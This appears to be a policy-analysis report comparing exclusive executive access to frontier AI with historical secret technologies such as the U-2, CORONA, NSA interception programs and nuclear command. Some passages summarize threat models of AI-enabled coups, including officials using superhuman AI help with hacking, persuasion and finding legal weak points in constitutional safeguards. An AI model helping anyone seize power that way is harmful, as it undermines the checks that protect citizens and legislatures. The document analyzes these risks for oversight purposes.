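# Whether exclusive executive access to frontier AI differs in kind from earlier classified technologies

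## What is being compared, and what would count as a difference in kind?

The United States has flown reconnaissance satellites, intercepted foreign communications (signals intelligence) and built nuclear weapons under rules that kept most legislators and judges from knowing what these programs could do. Artificial intelligence could now be kept secret in the same way. Exclusive executive access to frontier AI means that a president or government, and the agencies, armed forces and intelligence services under it, can use one of the most capable AI models of the day while the legislature and the courts cannot. Scholars disagree about whether that would be another state secret or a new kind of problem for the separation of powers, which lets each branch of government restrain the others.

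Suppose White House staff and the intelligence agencies can give a very capable model any question or task, but no congressional committee or judge can. Is that like owning a secret satellite? A satellite also gives the president something Congress lacks. Congress funds it, learns about it in closed briefings, and continues to legislate.

### Models, agents and secrets

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a developer sets by training the model on data. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that campaigns for tighter rules on frontier models, defines them as highly capable and general-purpose. A model at the frontier one year may not be there the next. Being general-purpose is the trait that matters for the comparison. In a paper on international security, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes frontier systems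 as capable of "broad, complex cognitive labor", meaning that they plan, reason and coordinate, and distinguishes them from narrow applications such as image recognition. An image-recognition program can count the aircraft in a satellite photograph, while a general model can also draft the memorandum about the aircraft, plan a response and write the speech defending it.

Besides answering questions, an AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a programming environment. AI companies want to build agents that could do any computer-based task as competently as a human expert. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), calls these fully capable agents. They are still a goal, and the paper discusses their effects in the future tense.

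Classification legally restricts information to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. It can cover a program's existence, its workings or only its products. The executive holds most classified information, partly because its agencies build and run the programs and partly because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Rozenshtein (2025) explains in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that control over intelligence and classification comes with that role. Congress can still declare war, withhold money, demand briefings and investigate, but it depends on the executive for the information it needs to do these things well. Courts can also lack information, because the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep sensitive evidence out of a lawsuit.

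### Four meanings of "access"

Congressional "access" to a capability can mean knowing that it exists, receiving what it produces, using it directly, or controlling who else may use it. A legislature can have one of these without the others. The handling of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 but did not fully release to the public, provides examples of nearly all of them.

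Knowing about a technology is the weakest form of access. A senator knows about a satellite once an official has told her that it is in orbit and roughly what it can photograph. According to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), Anthropic's executives gave the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos in May 2026, and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals-intelligence agency, briefed the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The House members watched the model find flaws in software, which is more than most legislators ever see of a satellite. The executive branch can lack even this knowledge. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models that companies run internally, warns that governments have little oversight of what those systems can do or how their owners use them.

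For a satellite, the products are photographs and analysts' reports. For a model, they might be a list of software flaws or a legal memorandum, and a committee could receive the memorandum without being told that a model wrote it. The executive chooses where the satellite's camera points, but everyone who looks at a photograph of an airfield sees the same airfield. A model's output, by contrast, depends on what somebody asked for, so a committee that receives answers to the executive's questions may still have no answers to its own.

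Using a model means giving it work, just as using a satellite means choosing its targets, which congressional committees do not do. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cites two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos. It was unclear how, though other organizations with access mostly searched their own systems for exploitable weaknesses. GovExec's account of Congress describes demonstrations and briefings but no use of the model. Not every executive agency had access either, so "the executive has it" may mean that one agency does. Anthropic had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks, but the agency could not use Mythos, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

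In practice, the satellite and the model differ most visibly in who controls other people's use of them. The executive owns its reconnaissance satellites and decides who sees the pictures. Anthropic owned Mythos and decided that around 40 organizations could have it, 12 of which it named. The NSA was a customer. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the danger of what the model can do from the danger of who decides which institutions get it, and finds that the power to decide is in private hands. A government can take over some of that power, for example through export controls. The Washington Post reported that lawmakers had asked the administration what analysis it did before imposing them on Anthropic's system, and the Center for American Progress objects to any president having sole control of such decisions. The 2026 rules on government review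 of models leave some of this unclear. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* asks whether a member of Congress could even tell which models the rules cover.

For this comparison, the executive has exclusive access to a capability if it can use it and the other branches cannot, whether or not they know of it. By that standard, Mythos was at most a partial case in the spring of 2026. Only part of the executive had access, Congress seems to have received only briefings, and several dozen outside organizations also had access.

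### Cowen's questions

The economist Tyler Cowen raised the allocation problem early, in a 2023 list of questions on his blog, Marginal Revolution, titled *AGI and the division of powers within government* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most mental work). He put the dramatic scenarios aside and assumed a system that could do at least some of five things: evaluate policies better than human analysts, sometimes outguess asset markets, devise the most effective campaign strategies, manage geopolitics better than people can, and write better Supreme Court opinions. If everyone could use it, as everyone could then use GPT-4, he saw little to worry about. The difficulties begin if the service is expensive, or if law or national security restricts it, because it is then unclear who inside government gets to consult it.

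Cowen asks whether any member of the House could query the system, whether that would give incumbents a large new advantage over challengers, and how anyone would stop less reliable members from passing the answers to foreign powers. He compares the security problem to putting every representative on the Senate Intelligence Committee. If the president could call the system a weapon of sorts and use it at will, Cowen asks whether the president could also veto other people's access, and whether the rival party's candidate would have any. If the national-security establishment could keep elected politicians away from the system, the executive might gain greatly, and he wonders whether the result would amount to a fourth branch of government. A party that held the presidency and both chambers might have a monopoly. He also asks whether access at the Federal Reserve would go only to the chair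 or to the staff as well, and whether a state governor with a pressing query could use the system.

The problem is different in a parliamentary system, where the government normally commands a majority in the legislature and much of the checking falls to the opposition. Cowen points out that if the British opposition were to have equal access, somebody would have to define which legal entity counts as "the party in opposition", and people might found a small party simply to get access. A minor coalition partner from Northern Ireland could also demand the system on equal terms. He suspects that all coalitions would become more fragile and pose greater security risks.

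Cowen answers none of these questions. But two items on his list, campaign strategy and court opinions, concern contests in which the president is often a party. That is why the questions about vetoes and rival candidates matter, and it is hard to think of similar questions about a reconnaissance satellite.

### Two positions

No one in this literature seems to make the full argument that a model held by the executive alone would be just another secret capability. This report reconstructs that position from authors who each hold part of it.

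In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. He classes the technology with nuclear weapons rather than the internet. He argues that the US military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country or seize power, but that old institutions stop it: laws, courts, elected government, and generals who refuse illegal orders. He would trust these institutions with superintelligence before he trusted a company's board. He prefers these checks even though he expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he would have the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

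In their guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Before a new capability affects society, developers have to turn it into products, users have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to change. Many of the limits on what AI can do therefore lie outside the model, and a better model does not remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss secret government capabilities, but their argument would imply that an agency with a superb model still needs money, legal authority and cooperation, some of which Congress and the courts can refuse. They also doubt that any lead lasts. Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) puts the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities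 at a few months at most, and notes that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. The same essay warns against unilateral executive action that bypasses normal lawmaking, so it should not be read as support for exclusive access.

On the other side, Rozenshtein grants that the telegraph, radio and television all enlarged the presidency, but he argues that human limits kept those gains in check and that AI removes those limits, causing a "structural transformation". O'Keefe and colleagues add that American checks on executive power date from a very different technological era and may rest on assumptions that AI will upset, such as that human beings carry out the president's orders and sometimes refuse or talk to a reporter. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that exclusivity is itself the danger. Senior officials with sole access to superhuman help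 with strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking could build up enough power to stage a coup. Their report also says such help could be used to find legal weak points in constitutional safeguards, in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) observes that whoever holds a decisive advantage over foreign states also holds it over the rest of their own country.

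These authors make different claims. Davidson and colleagues consider AI that is more capable than people and controlled by a few. Rozenshtein thinks today's tools are enough to strengthen presidents. His main example of control over the bureaucracy is the Department of Government Efficiency's use of Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer, Meta, published the parameters, so Congress could have run it too. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the executive to gain even where everyone has the same models, because it acts as a unit and has more tasks to hand over to AI. Evidence that AI strengthens presidents is therefore not enough to show the effect of exclusive access, since presidents may only be getting more out of a tool that everybody has.

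### Kind and degree

In this report, exclusive executive access to frontier AI differs in kind from earlier secret technologies if it makes the checks built for them fail even when the people responsible apply those checks fully. It differs in degree if the same checks are enough once Congress or the courts strengthen them. Without a definition like this, "different in kind" can easily come to mean "very big", and the claim can't be tested.

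The word "fully" excludes cases where oversight failed because it was barely exercised. Aschenbrenner remarks that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Because there was hardly any oversight, the episode is weak evidence about whether the bomb could escape congressional control. A more informative case would be a committee that had prompt briefings, cleared staff and control of the budget but still could not restrain what the executive did with the capability.

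The line between strengthening a check and replacing it is less clear. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests that Congress's checking role needs recalibration because an AI system might eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies, citing the Senate's power to confirm principal officers as an example. If the Senate could solve the problem by voting on more appointments, or on AI systems as well as officers, the difference would be one of degree. If Congress could do its job only with a comparable model of its own, that would look more like a difference in kind, since no legislature needed its own satellite to oversee satellites. Under this definition, a larger effect is not enough to make a difference in kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* likens the effect of computers on the balance between state and citizen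 to a gust of wind and that of AGI to a hurricane, but even an effect that much larger may require only stronger versions of existing checks.

Five tests bear on the matter:

- **Breadth.** How much of the government's work does the capability improve? A long list of tasks is not enough. Breadth threatens the checks when it extends to the contests between the branches, such as litigation, public persuasion and the drafting of legal justifications.
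- **Duration of exclusivity.** The time lead is how long the executive has a given level of capability before anyone else gets it. Kapoor and Narayanan think a few months too short to build a policy on. Aschenbrenner thinks that a few months could decide a war. The lead has to be set against how fast the executive can act on it and how fast Congress and the courts can respond.
- **Self-reinforcement.** Does using the capability enlarge or prolong the advantage? A model that helped to build its successor might do this, and so might one that helped its owner keep rivals away from the technology.
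- **Dependence on people.** Secret programs have needed analysts, engineers and officers, any of whom could object, resign or leak. How many of them does an AI program still need, and could those who remain stop anything?
- **Whether the old checks work.** This is the definition itself, put to use. The other four supply reasons why a check might fail, and the executive could do well on all of them while a well-run committee still kept hold of the budget.

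The last test is demanding because AI inside national-security secrecy is what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box," a phrase Rozenshtein takes up. The outer box is classification, and the inner one is a system that even its designers cannot fully explain. The executive can open the outer box to a committee by clearing its members and briefing them, but it may be unable to open the inner one.

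## What did reconnaissance satellites and signals intelligence give the executive?

Before it had reconnaissance satellites, the United States had the U-2, a light CIA aircraft that flew at about 70,000 feet and photographed the Soviet Union between July 1956 and May 1960. A committee of intelligence agencies and armed services chose the targets, looking for long-range bombers, guided missiles and nuclear plants. It sent President Eisenhower a written justification with each flight plan. Eisenhower feared a flight could start a war and at first allowed only ten days of flights over Soviet territory, according to an internal CIA history of the program (CIA, 1992).

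Almost nobody in Congress knew about the U-2. In February 1956 Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told two senators, Richard Russell and Leverett Saltonstall. On their advice he also briefed Clarence Cannon and John Taber of the House Appropriations Committee. For four years no other member had official knowledge of the aircraft. The House Armed Services Committee got its first briefing after the Soviets had brought one down. Many more legislators received intelligence from the U-2 without knowing its source, because the estimates of Soviet strength that Dulles gave their committees drew partly on its photographs.

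The flights over the Soviet Union ended on May 1, 1960, when a missile disabled Francis Gary Powers's plane near Sverdlovsk. CIA officials assumed that no pilot could survive such a crash, so they kept to a cover story, and NASA announced that a weather plane had gone missing over Turkey. But the Soviets had captured Powers alive and recovered much of the plane. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev released these facts gradually so that Washington would keep repeating the cover story.

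CORONA, the first American photographic satellite program, put no pilot at risk. The satellite exposed film and dropped it in a capsule, which an Air Force plane caught in mid-air. The first successful camera mission, in August 1960, yielded more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA volume of histories and declassified documents. The pictures were sharp enough to find a launch site but too coarse to follow a person. *CORONA*, by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, gives a ground resolution of 40 feet for the earliest missions and 5 to 7 feet for the last camera system. Ruffner (1995) notes in *CORONA* that the program remained among the country's most closely guarded secrets until President Clinton ordered its early imagery declassified in 1995.

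### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. That autumn, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash program. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, finds no solid evidence behind the number. Air Force analysts had earlier predicted 500 Soviet bombers. Kaplan writes that when the bombers did not appear, the analysts essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure.

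The belief that the United States was falling behind became known as the "missile gap". The table shows how many launchers American analysts thought the Soviet Union had, or would have, in 1961. Later analysis put the number at four in mid-1961.

| Date of estimate | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of the range |
| August 1960 | between the services' figures | about 200 | about 50 |
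| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 |

Eisenhower had good grounds to doubt the missile gap, but the record doesn't show that he knew it was false and kept quiet to protect the U-2, as is often said. By April 1960 an interagency group had gone through about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. But the U-2 had never covered large parts of the Soviet Union, and the Air Force argued that the missiles were in the parts it had missed. Proving that there was no large force required pictures of nearly everywhere it could be. Eisenhower's defense secretary, Thomas Gates, did tell a House committee in closed session in January 1960 that there was no gap, but he based this on a change in method. Analysts now judged what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. The official estimates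 Eisenhower received still forecast a Soviet buildup.

He could not share even those grounds, because until May 1960 citing the photographs would have meant admitting that American aircraft were violating Soviet airspace. A week after Gates testified, Dulles faced two Senate committees under Lyndon Johnson in what the CIA's historians call the roughest hearing of the controversy. Senators wanted to know why the government had changed its yardstick. When Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, pressed him on Soviet test failures, Dulles replied that the sources were highly sensitive, and the senators remained skeptical. The loss of Powers's plane made the U-2 public and ended the flights, but CORONA still had to be kept secret. When Kennedy and Johnson separately asked what would replace the U-2, Dulles answered only in general terms and told the White House that he would say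 no more unless it instructed him to.

The same secrecy gave the Air Force a chance to promote its own view of the Soviet threat. In 1958 Senator Symington heard from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who now worked for the company that made the Atlas missile, that the Soviets had tested far more ICBMs than the six the CIA counted. Symington took him along to confront Dulles. The senator had never seen the photographs, but people with their own stake in a large Soviet threat were supplying him with numbers. Although the executive alone controlled the sensor, others could still make claims about what it had found, and agencies within the executive disagreed. The Air Force held back the evidence for its list of suspected launch sites until an interagency committee demanded it.

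Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap, and accounts differ on how much he had been told about it. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, uses a letter from Dulles to refute the story that nobody told Kennedy anything. Dulles briefed him for about two hours on July 23, 1960, and covered Soviet missiles. When Kennedy asked how the United States itself stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, claims that CIA briefers told Kennedy during the campaign that there was no gap. That claim is hard to reconcile with *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*, a CIA history available from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. It describes Dulles as keeping very close to the written estimates, which were alarming. One from February 1960 warned that 1961 could bring the Soviets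 their best chance of a decided military, political and psychological advantage.

So the intelligence that reached Congress helped the challenger. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who often accompanied Dulles, recalled that people who wanted a new administration found support in the estimates. He also remembered Dulles ordering a chart to prove that the agency had not "cooked the books for the election".

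Vice President Nixon faced a similar problem over Cuba that autumn. Kennedy's staff called for helping Cuban exiles overthrow Fidel Castro, which Nixon knew the government was already secretly preparing to do. In the final debate he called Kennedy's proposals dangerously irresponsible, and he later wrote in his memoirs that he had no choice but to attack the idea to protect the operation. Nixon's account is self-serving, but secrecy did prevent him from defending his own administration's policy.

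### How September 1961 changed the count

Three kinds of evidence lowered the estimate of Soviet ICBMs. Satellite pictures from June and July 1961 showed ICBM complexes under construction, so analysts learned what a deployment site looked like. Data from the Soviet test range pointed to new missiles that were not yet ready. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, had reported in the spring that Khrushchev was bluffing. Many suspected sites turned out not to be ICBM complexes.

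The State Department's text of the September 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate* puts Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers able to hit the United States. Analysts now believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to place ICBMs. They concluded that Moscow had decided to build only a few of its powerful but cumbersome first missiles and wait for a smaller model. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and estimated about 50 launchers. But the same analysts also counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

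Four days later the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, published the main finding. In October the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were far superior, without saying how the government knew. In a White House recording quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kennedy later joked that he was one of those who had spread the myth.

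Secrecy hurt Eisenhower and Nixon in the 1960 debate over the missile gap, though it is hard to say how much. If Eisenhower had published every U-2 photograph, the public would have learned that the cameras had found no missile bases in the areas they had covered, but the Air Force would have pointed to the areas they hadn't. The first satellite film came back in August, but significant amounts of useful imagery arrived only in December, after the election. A year later, the Kennedy administration had better evidence and could choose when to release the conclusion. A president with a secret sensor can announce what suits him without releasing the proof, but he can't easily win a domestic argument that depends on showing it.

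### Telegrams and the watch list

Signals intelligence poses a different problem, because it can also intercept the messages of people in Washington. In August 1945 the Army's code-breakers asked the three main international telegraph companies in the United States, RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International, to keep handing over traffic as they had under wartime censorship. The companies' lawyers worried that this was illegal. In 1947 the defense secretary, James Forrestal, assured company executives that the Truman administration would protect them from prosecution. Nobody appears to have renewed the assurance after 1949, but the companies kept handing over telegrams. The NSA took over the arrangement, called Project SHAMROCK, after the agency was created in 1952.

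Under SHAMROCK, couriers carried copies of telegrams to Washington for years. In the 1960s the telegraph companies switched to magnetic tape, and the NSA could then search the traffic by computer for chosen names and words. Toward the end of the program, NSA analysts were reading about 150,000 telegrams a month. SHAMROCK ran for nearly thirty years, until Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended it in May 1975. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, judged it to be probably the largest government interception program ever to affect Americans and found no court warrants authorizing it.

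The NSA also kept a "watch list" of names to search for in international communications. The list began in the early 1960s, grew quickly in 1967 as the Army and the FBI looked for foreign influence on antiwar and civil rights groups, and received a formal charter and the name MINARET in 1969. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, told the committee that between 1967 and 1973 the lists held about 1,200 American names, plus about 450 on a separate list for drug trafficking. The agency issued some 3,900 reports over that period. Under the 1969 charter, these reports did not identify the NSA as their source, so many officials who read them could not have told a court or a committee where the information came from.

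Two of the names belonged to sitting senators, Church and Howard Baker, a Republican from Tennessee. This became public only in 2013, when the National Security Archive obtained a fuller text of the NSA's internal history. Martin Luther King Jr., Muhammad Ali and the newspaper columnists Tom Wicker and Art Buchwald were also on the list. The NSA's historian called the practice "disreputable if not outright illegal". Neither senator oversaw the agency at the time, though both later sat on the committee that exposed the practice. The public record does not seem to show what the NSA collected about them or whether anyone in the White House used it. The episode therefore proves that the executive used the capability against legislators, but not that it gained leverage over them.

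A court ruling helped end MINARET. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups in the name of national security. Attorney General Elliot Richardson relied on that decision in October 1973 when he told the NSA to stop sending the FBI and the Secret Service information from the watch list. The justices had not known that the list existed, but their ruling restrained the secret program because the attorney general took it seriously.

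### Church's warning

On August 17, 1975, Church said on *Meet the Press* that the government's ability to monitor messages could at any time be "turned around on the American people", leaving them with no privacy and "no place to hide". He warned that if a dictator ever took over, the technology could let him impose total tyranny, because the government could detect even the most careful attempt to organize resistance.

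Church's argument was an early version of the claim people now make about AI. He thought a secret technology had become so capable that it changed what a bad government could do, whatever the present one intended. His case was stronger than some current ones in at least one way, because his committee had files showing misuse. The committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's had let agencies handle political intelligence. Under Kennedy, for instance, the FBI had wiretapped a congressional staff member while the administration was fighting over sugar imports.

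Church still saw a use for the old checks. He wanted the agencies to operate within the law and under proper supervision, and Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and a special court for surveillance warrants. His warning therefore describes a difference in degree, though the extreme case is terrifying. Hardly anyone had applied the checks before 1975. In November of that year he described SHAMROCK in open session over the Ford administration's objections, and a committee could have done the same much earlier if it had asked.

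### A rival in 1968 and an overseer in 2014

The clearest case of a president using interception against a political rival came in the last week of the 1968 campaign. President Johnson was trying to bring South Vietnam to peace talks in Paris, which might have helped Vice President Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon. The NSA was reading cables between South Vietnam's embassy in Washington and Saigon, and the CIA was listening in the office of South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu. From these sources and a tip, Johnson learned that people around Nixon were urging Thieu to stay away from the talks. He had the FBI tap the embassy's telephone and follow Anna Chennault, a Republican fundraiser. On November 2 the FBI overheard her telling the ambassador to hold on because "we are going to win".

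That evening Johnson called Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, and described it as treason. Nixon telephoned the next day to deny any part in it. On November 4, the day before the election, Johnson asked his senior advisers whether to make the story public. Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued that no president could use intercepts or wiretaps for politics, and Clark Clifford, the defense secretary, thought disclosure might be bad for the country. Johnson kept quiet, and Humphrey, who also knew, did not use the story. Nixon won the popular vote by less than one percentage point.

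As in 1960, publishing the intelligence would have exposed its source. It would also have revealed that the government had been spying on an ally and watching the opposing campaign. Even without publishing the intercepts, Johnson could confront Dirksen in private, and Nixon had to assume that the president might talk. The surveillance is hard to classify as either foreign intelligence or domestic politics, because it had a lawful foreign purpose and the same conversation mattered to both the peace talks and the election.

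In 2014 the CIA disclosed to Senate Intelligence Committee leaders that it had searched a computer network used by the committee's staff. The committee had been investigating the agency's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects since 2009. Its staff read CIA documents at a CIA site, on a network that the agency ran, with a separate drive that agency employees were supposed to stay out of. In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders that employees had searched the network because they suspected the staff had obtained an internal CIA review without permission. The chairwoman, Dianne Feinstein, disclosed the search in a Senate speech on March 11. Brennan first denied wrongdoing, but in July the CIA's inspector general reported that five employees, two lawyers and three information-technology staff, had improperly accessed the drive or caused others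 to do so. Employees had also read some of the Senate staff's emails. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders.

The CIA did this through its control of the overseers' computers, without using satellites or listening posts. The agency had also asked the Justice Department to investigate the Senate staff, but the inspector general found that the request was based on inaccurate information. The executive had seen inside an investigation of itself, but this did not stop the investigation, and the committee published a long summary of its findings that December.

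The contrast between old secret tools that pointed abroad and AI that could be used at home therefore holds for satellites but not for interception. It holds for satellites mostly because of the limits of what a camera can see. The CIA had U-2s photograph American installations in 1956 so that its interpreters could practice on places resembling Soviet targets, but Eisenhower could learn nothing about Senator Symington from pictures of an American airfield. An intercepted telegram or phone call can reveal whom a senator is talking to, what a candidate plans or which documents an investigator has found. Anyone who argues that AI is new because a president could use it against the other branches has to account for the events of 1968 and 2014.

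### What neither technology could do

Reconnaissance satellites and signals intelligence could not plan a policy, write a legal opinion or take over the daily work of an agency. Johnson learned from intercepts what Chennault had said, but interception could not decide whether to publish it, draft a statement that would protect the source or work out how Nixon would answer. He asked Rusk and Clifford, who talked him out of publishing. A satellite could not argue a case before Johnson's Senate committees either, so Dulles had to do that himself, with charts that his staff had made. Both capabilities also created jobs. Before the U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union, the CIA had expanded its photo-interpretation staff, doubled the authorized number again and moved everyone to larger offices to handle the expected film.

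General-purpose cognitive labor might fill that gap, but the missile controversy suggests a limit. In February 1960 Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's guided-missile analysts, reported to Dulles on the hunt for Soviet launch sites. Only ten to twelve full-time analysts in his part of the agency worked on the problem, and they could not get through all the material the government already had. Yet he thought doubling or tripling the effort would probably not speed progress much over the next year or two. The analysts had no pictures of most of the places where the missiles might be.

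## Have earlier technologies shifted power from Congress to the president?

American presidents gained power from new technology long before artificial intelligence. In *The Imperial Presidency* (1973), the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. traced how presidents from Washington to Nixon increasingly acted without Congress. Rozenshtein argues that technology has always driven part of this growth in presidential power. Lincoln ran the Civil War by telegraph. Franklin Roosevelt, Kennedy and Reagan spoke directly to the public by radio and then television, and Trump uses social media.

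This history is the best argument that AI does not differ in kind from earlier technologies. Presidents gained power with each of them, and Congress still passes budgets and impeaches presidents. On this view, showing that AI will strengthen the president, even greatly, does not show a difference in kind, because the atomic bomb also had a very large effect.

Technology explains only part of the growth in presidential power, though. Rozenshtein's own examples of emergency power include Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports and Roosevelt's closing of every bank in March 1933, which he did under a law Congress had passed. Neither depended on a new invention. When presidential power and technology grow together, people can easily attribute to technology what came from a war or a statute.

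### Nuclear weapons

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but a president can order a nuclear strike without asking Congress, the cabinet or anyone else. No statute spells out this authority, which rests on the president's role as commander in chief and on practice since August 1945, when Truman, after the bombing of Nagasaki, told the military not to drop another atomic bomb without his express order. To give such an order today, a president would identify himself to the Pentagon with a code. The officers on duty would check that the order came from him but would not judge whether it was wise, and land-based missiles could launch within minutes. Nobody can veto the order, though an officer may refuse it if it is illegal, as Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017.

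Congress also wrote an unusual secrecy rule for the bomb. Information normally becomes classified when an official decides to classify it, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data about making or using atomic weapons unless the government chose to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as anyone has the idea, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. In 1979 the government used the rule's successor to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

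Two books argue that the bomb changed the whole constitutional order. In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills treats the Manhattan Project as the model for how presidents later used their power. The executive had built a huge enterprise with money whose purpose most members of Congress did not know, and the project had succeeded. After the war, the weapon needed constant protection and a commander who was always ready, so presidents kept the secrecy and the emergency footing in peacetime. Wills thinks they carried these habits into covert operations and undeclared wars that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

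Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, makes a more legal argument in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). A president who wanted a conventional war needed a vote in Congress and a great many people willing to fight. Scarry traces the first requirement to the Constitution's clause on declaring war and the second to the Second Amendment, which she reads as spreading control of the nation's arms across the population. A nuclear strike needs neither, so she concludes that the country can't keep both nuclear weapons and the Constitution.

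Scarry is persuasive about the order to launch. Even if Congress knew everything about the arsenal and controlled all its funding, it could not debate an attack in the few minutes a launch might take. It could pass a law barring first use of nuclear weapons without a declaration of war. Members have introduced such bills, but none has passed, so it is unclear whether the check has failed or Congress has declined to use it. Wills's larger claim is harder to establish. The Cold War would have given presidents reasons for secrecy and undeclared wars even without the bomb, and Lincoln had stretched his war powers eighty years before it existed. The bomb is also useless in most disputes between the branches, such as a conflict with a Senate committee or a lawsuit.

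### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The 1946 act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, one of the most powerful committees Congress has ever had. It had nine senators and nine representatives, lasted until 1977, and had sole jurisdiction over every bill on civilian or military nuclear power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. Most committees have to ask for secret information, but the law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the bombs, to keep this one "fully and currently informed".

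The committee also had influence over spending. From 1951, three of its members sat on the Senate Appropriations Committee whenever it considered atomic matters, which according to Power Magazine amounted to handing over the Senate's power of the purse. House appropriators refused to make a similar concession.

Members used this position to change how the executive handled the weapons. Late in 1960, several of them toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They saw American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very little guarding them, and they took their concerns to the Kennedy administration. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. The legislators could exert this influence without nuclear weapons of their own because they had clearances, had visited the bases and had a physicist who could tell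 them what would work.

This is the best evidence that a legislature can oversee a secret technology if it makes a serious effort. But the committee did not always restrain the executive. Senator Brien McMahon, an early chairman, wanted the country to rely more heavily on nuclear weapons. The committee also kept its information from the rest of Congress, so knowledge of the arsenal could be limited to its eighteen members and their staff. The committee had no part in a decision to launch.

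Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in *Public Law 95-110* (1977) and required the Energy Department and the nuclear regulators to keep the ordinary committees fully and currently informed instead. The duty to inform Congress survived, but knowledge and power were no longer concentrated in one committee. Almost thirty years later, the 9/11 Commission suggested the joint committee as a model for overseeing intelligence.

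### From the telegraph to television

None of the communications technologies on Rozenshtein's list was available only to the president. Newspapers and members of Congress could send telegrams, as Lincoln could. His government took control of telegraph lines during the Civil War, but Congress had authorized this in January 1862.

Radio and television gave the president a different advantage because he is one person. He can decide to make a speech and deliver it that evening, while Congress has hundreds of members who disagree with each other. Around 1970, Nixon often defended his Vietnam policies on television, and the networks did not give his opponents in Congress equal time. A former House aide quoted in *Congress and the Internet* (Oleszek, 2007) says that Democratic leaders' frustration with this gave them a reason to televise the House's own debates.

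Congress mostly kept television cameras out until the 1970s. Broadcasters showed the opening of the House in 1947 but could not film its ordinary debates. In 1952, Speaker Sam Rayburn banned cameras from House committee hearings as well, on the ground that no rule allowed them. Members worried about grandstanding and about how they would look if they were filmed reading the newspaper. Live coverage of the House began in March 1979. The Senate followed in 1986, largely because senators saw that House members were getting the attention, though many also wanted a way to answer the White House.

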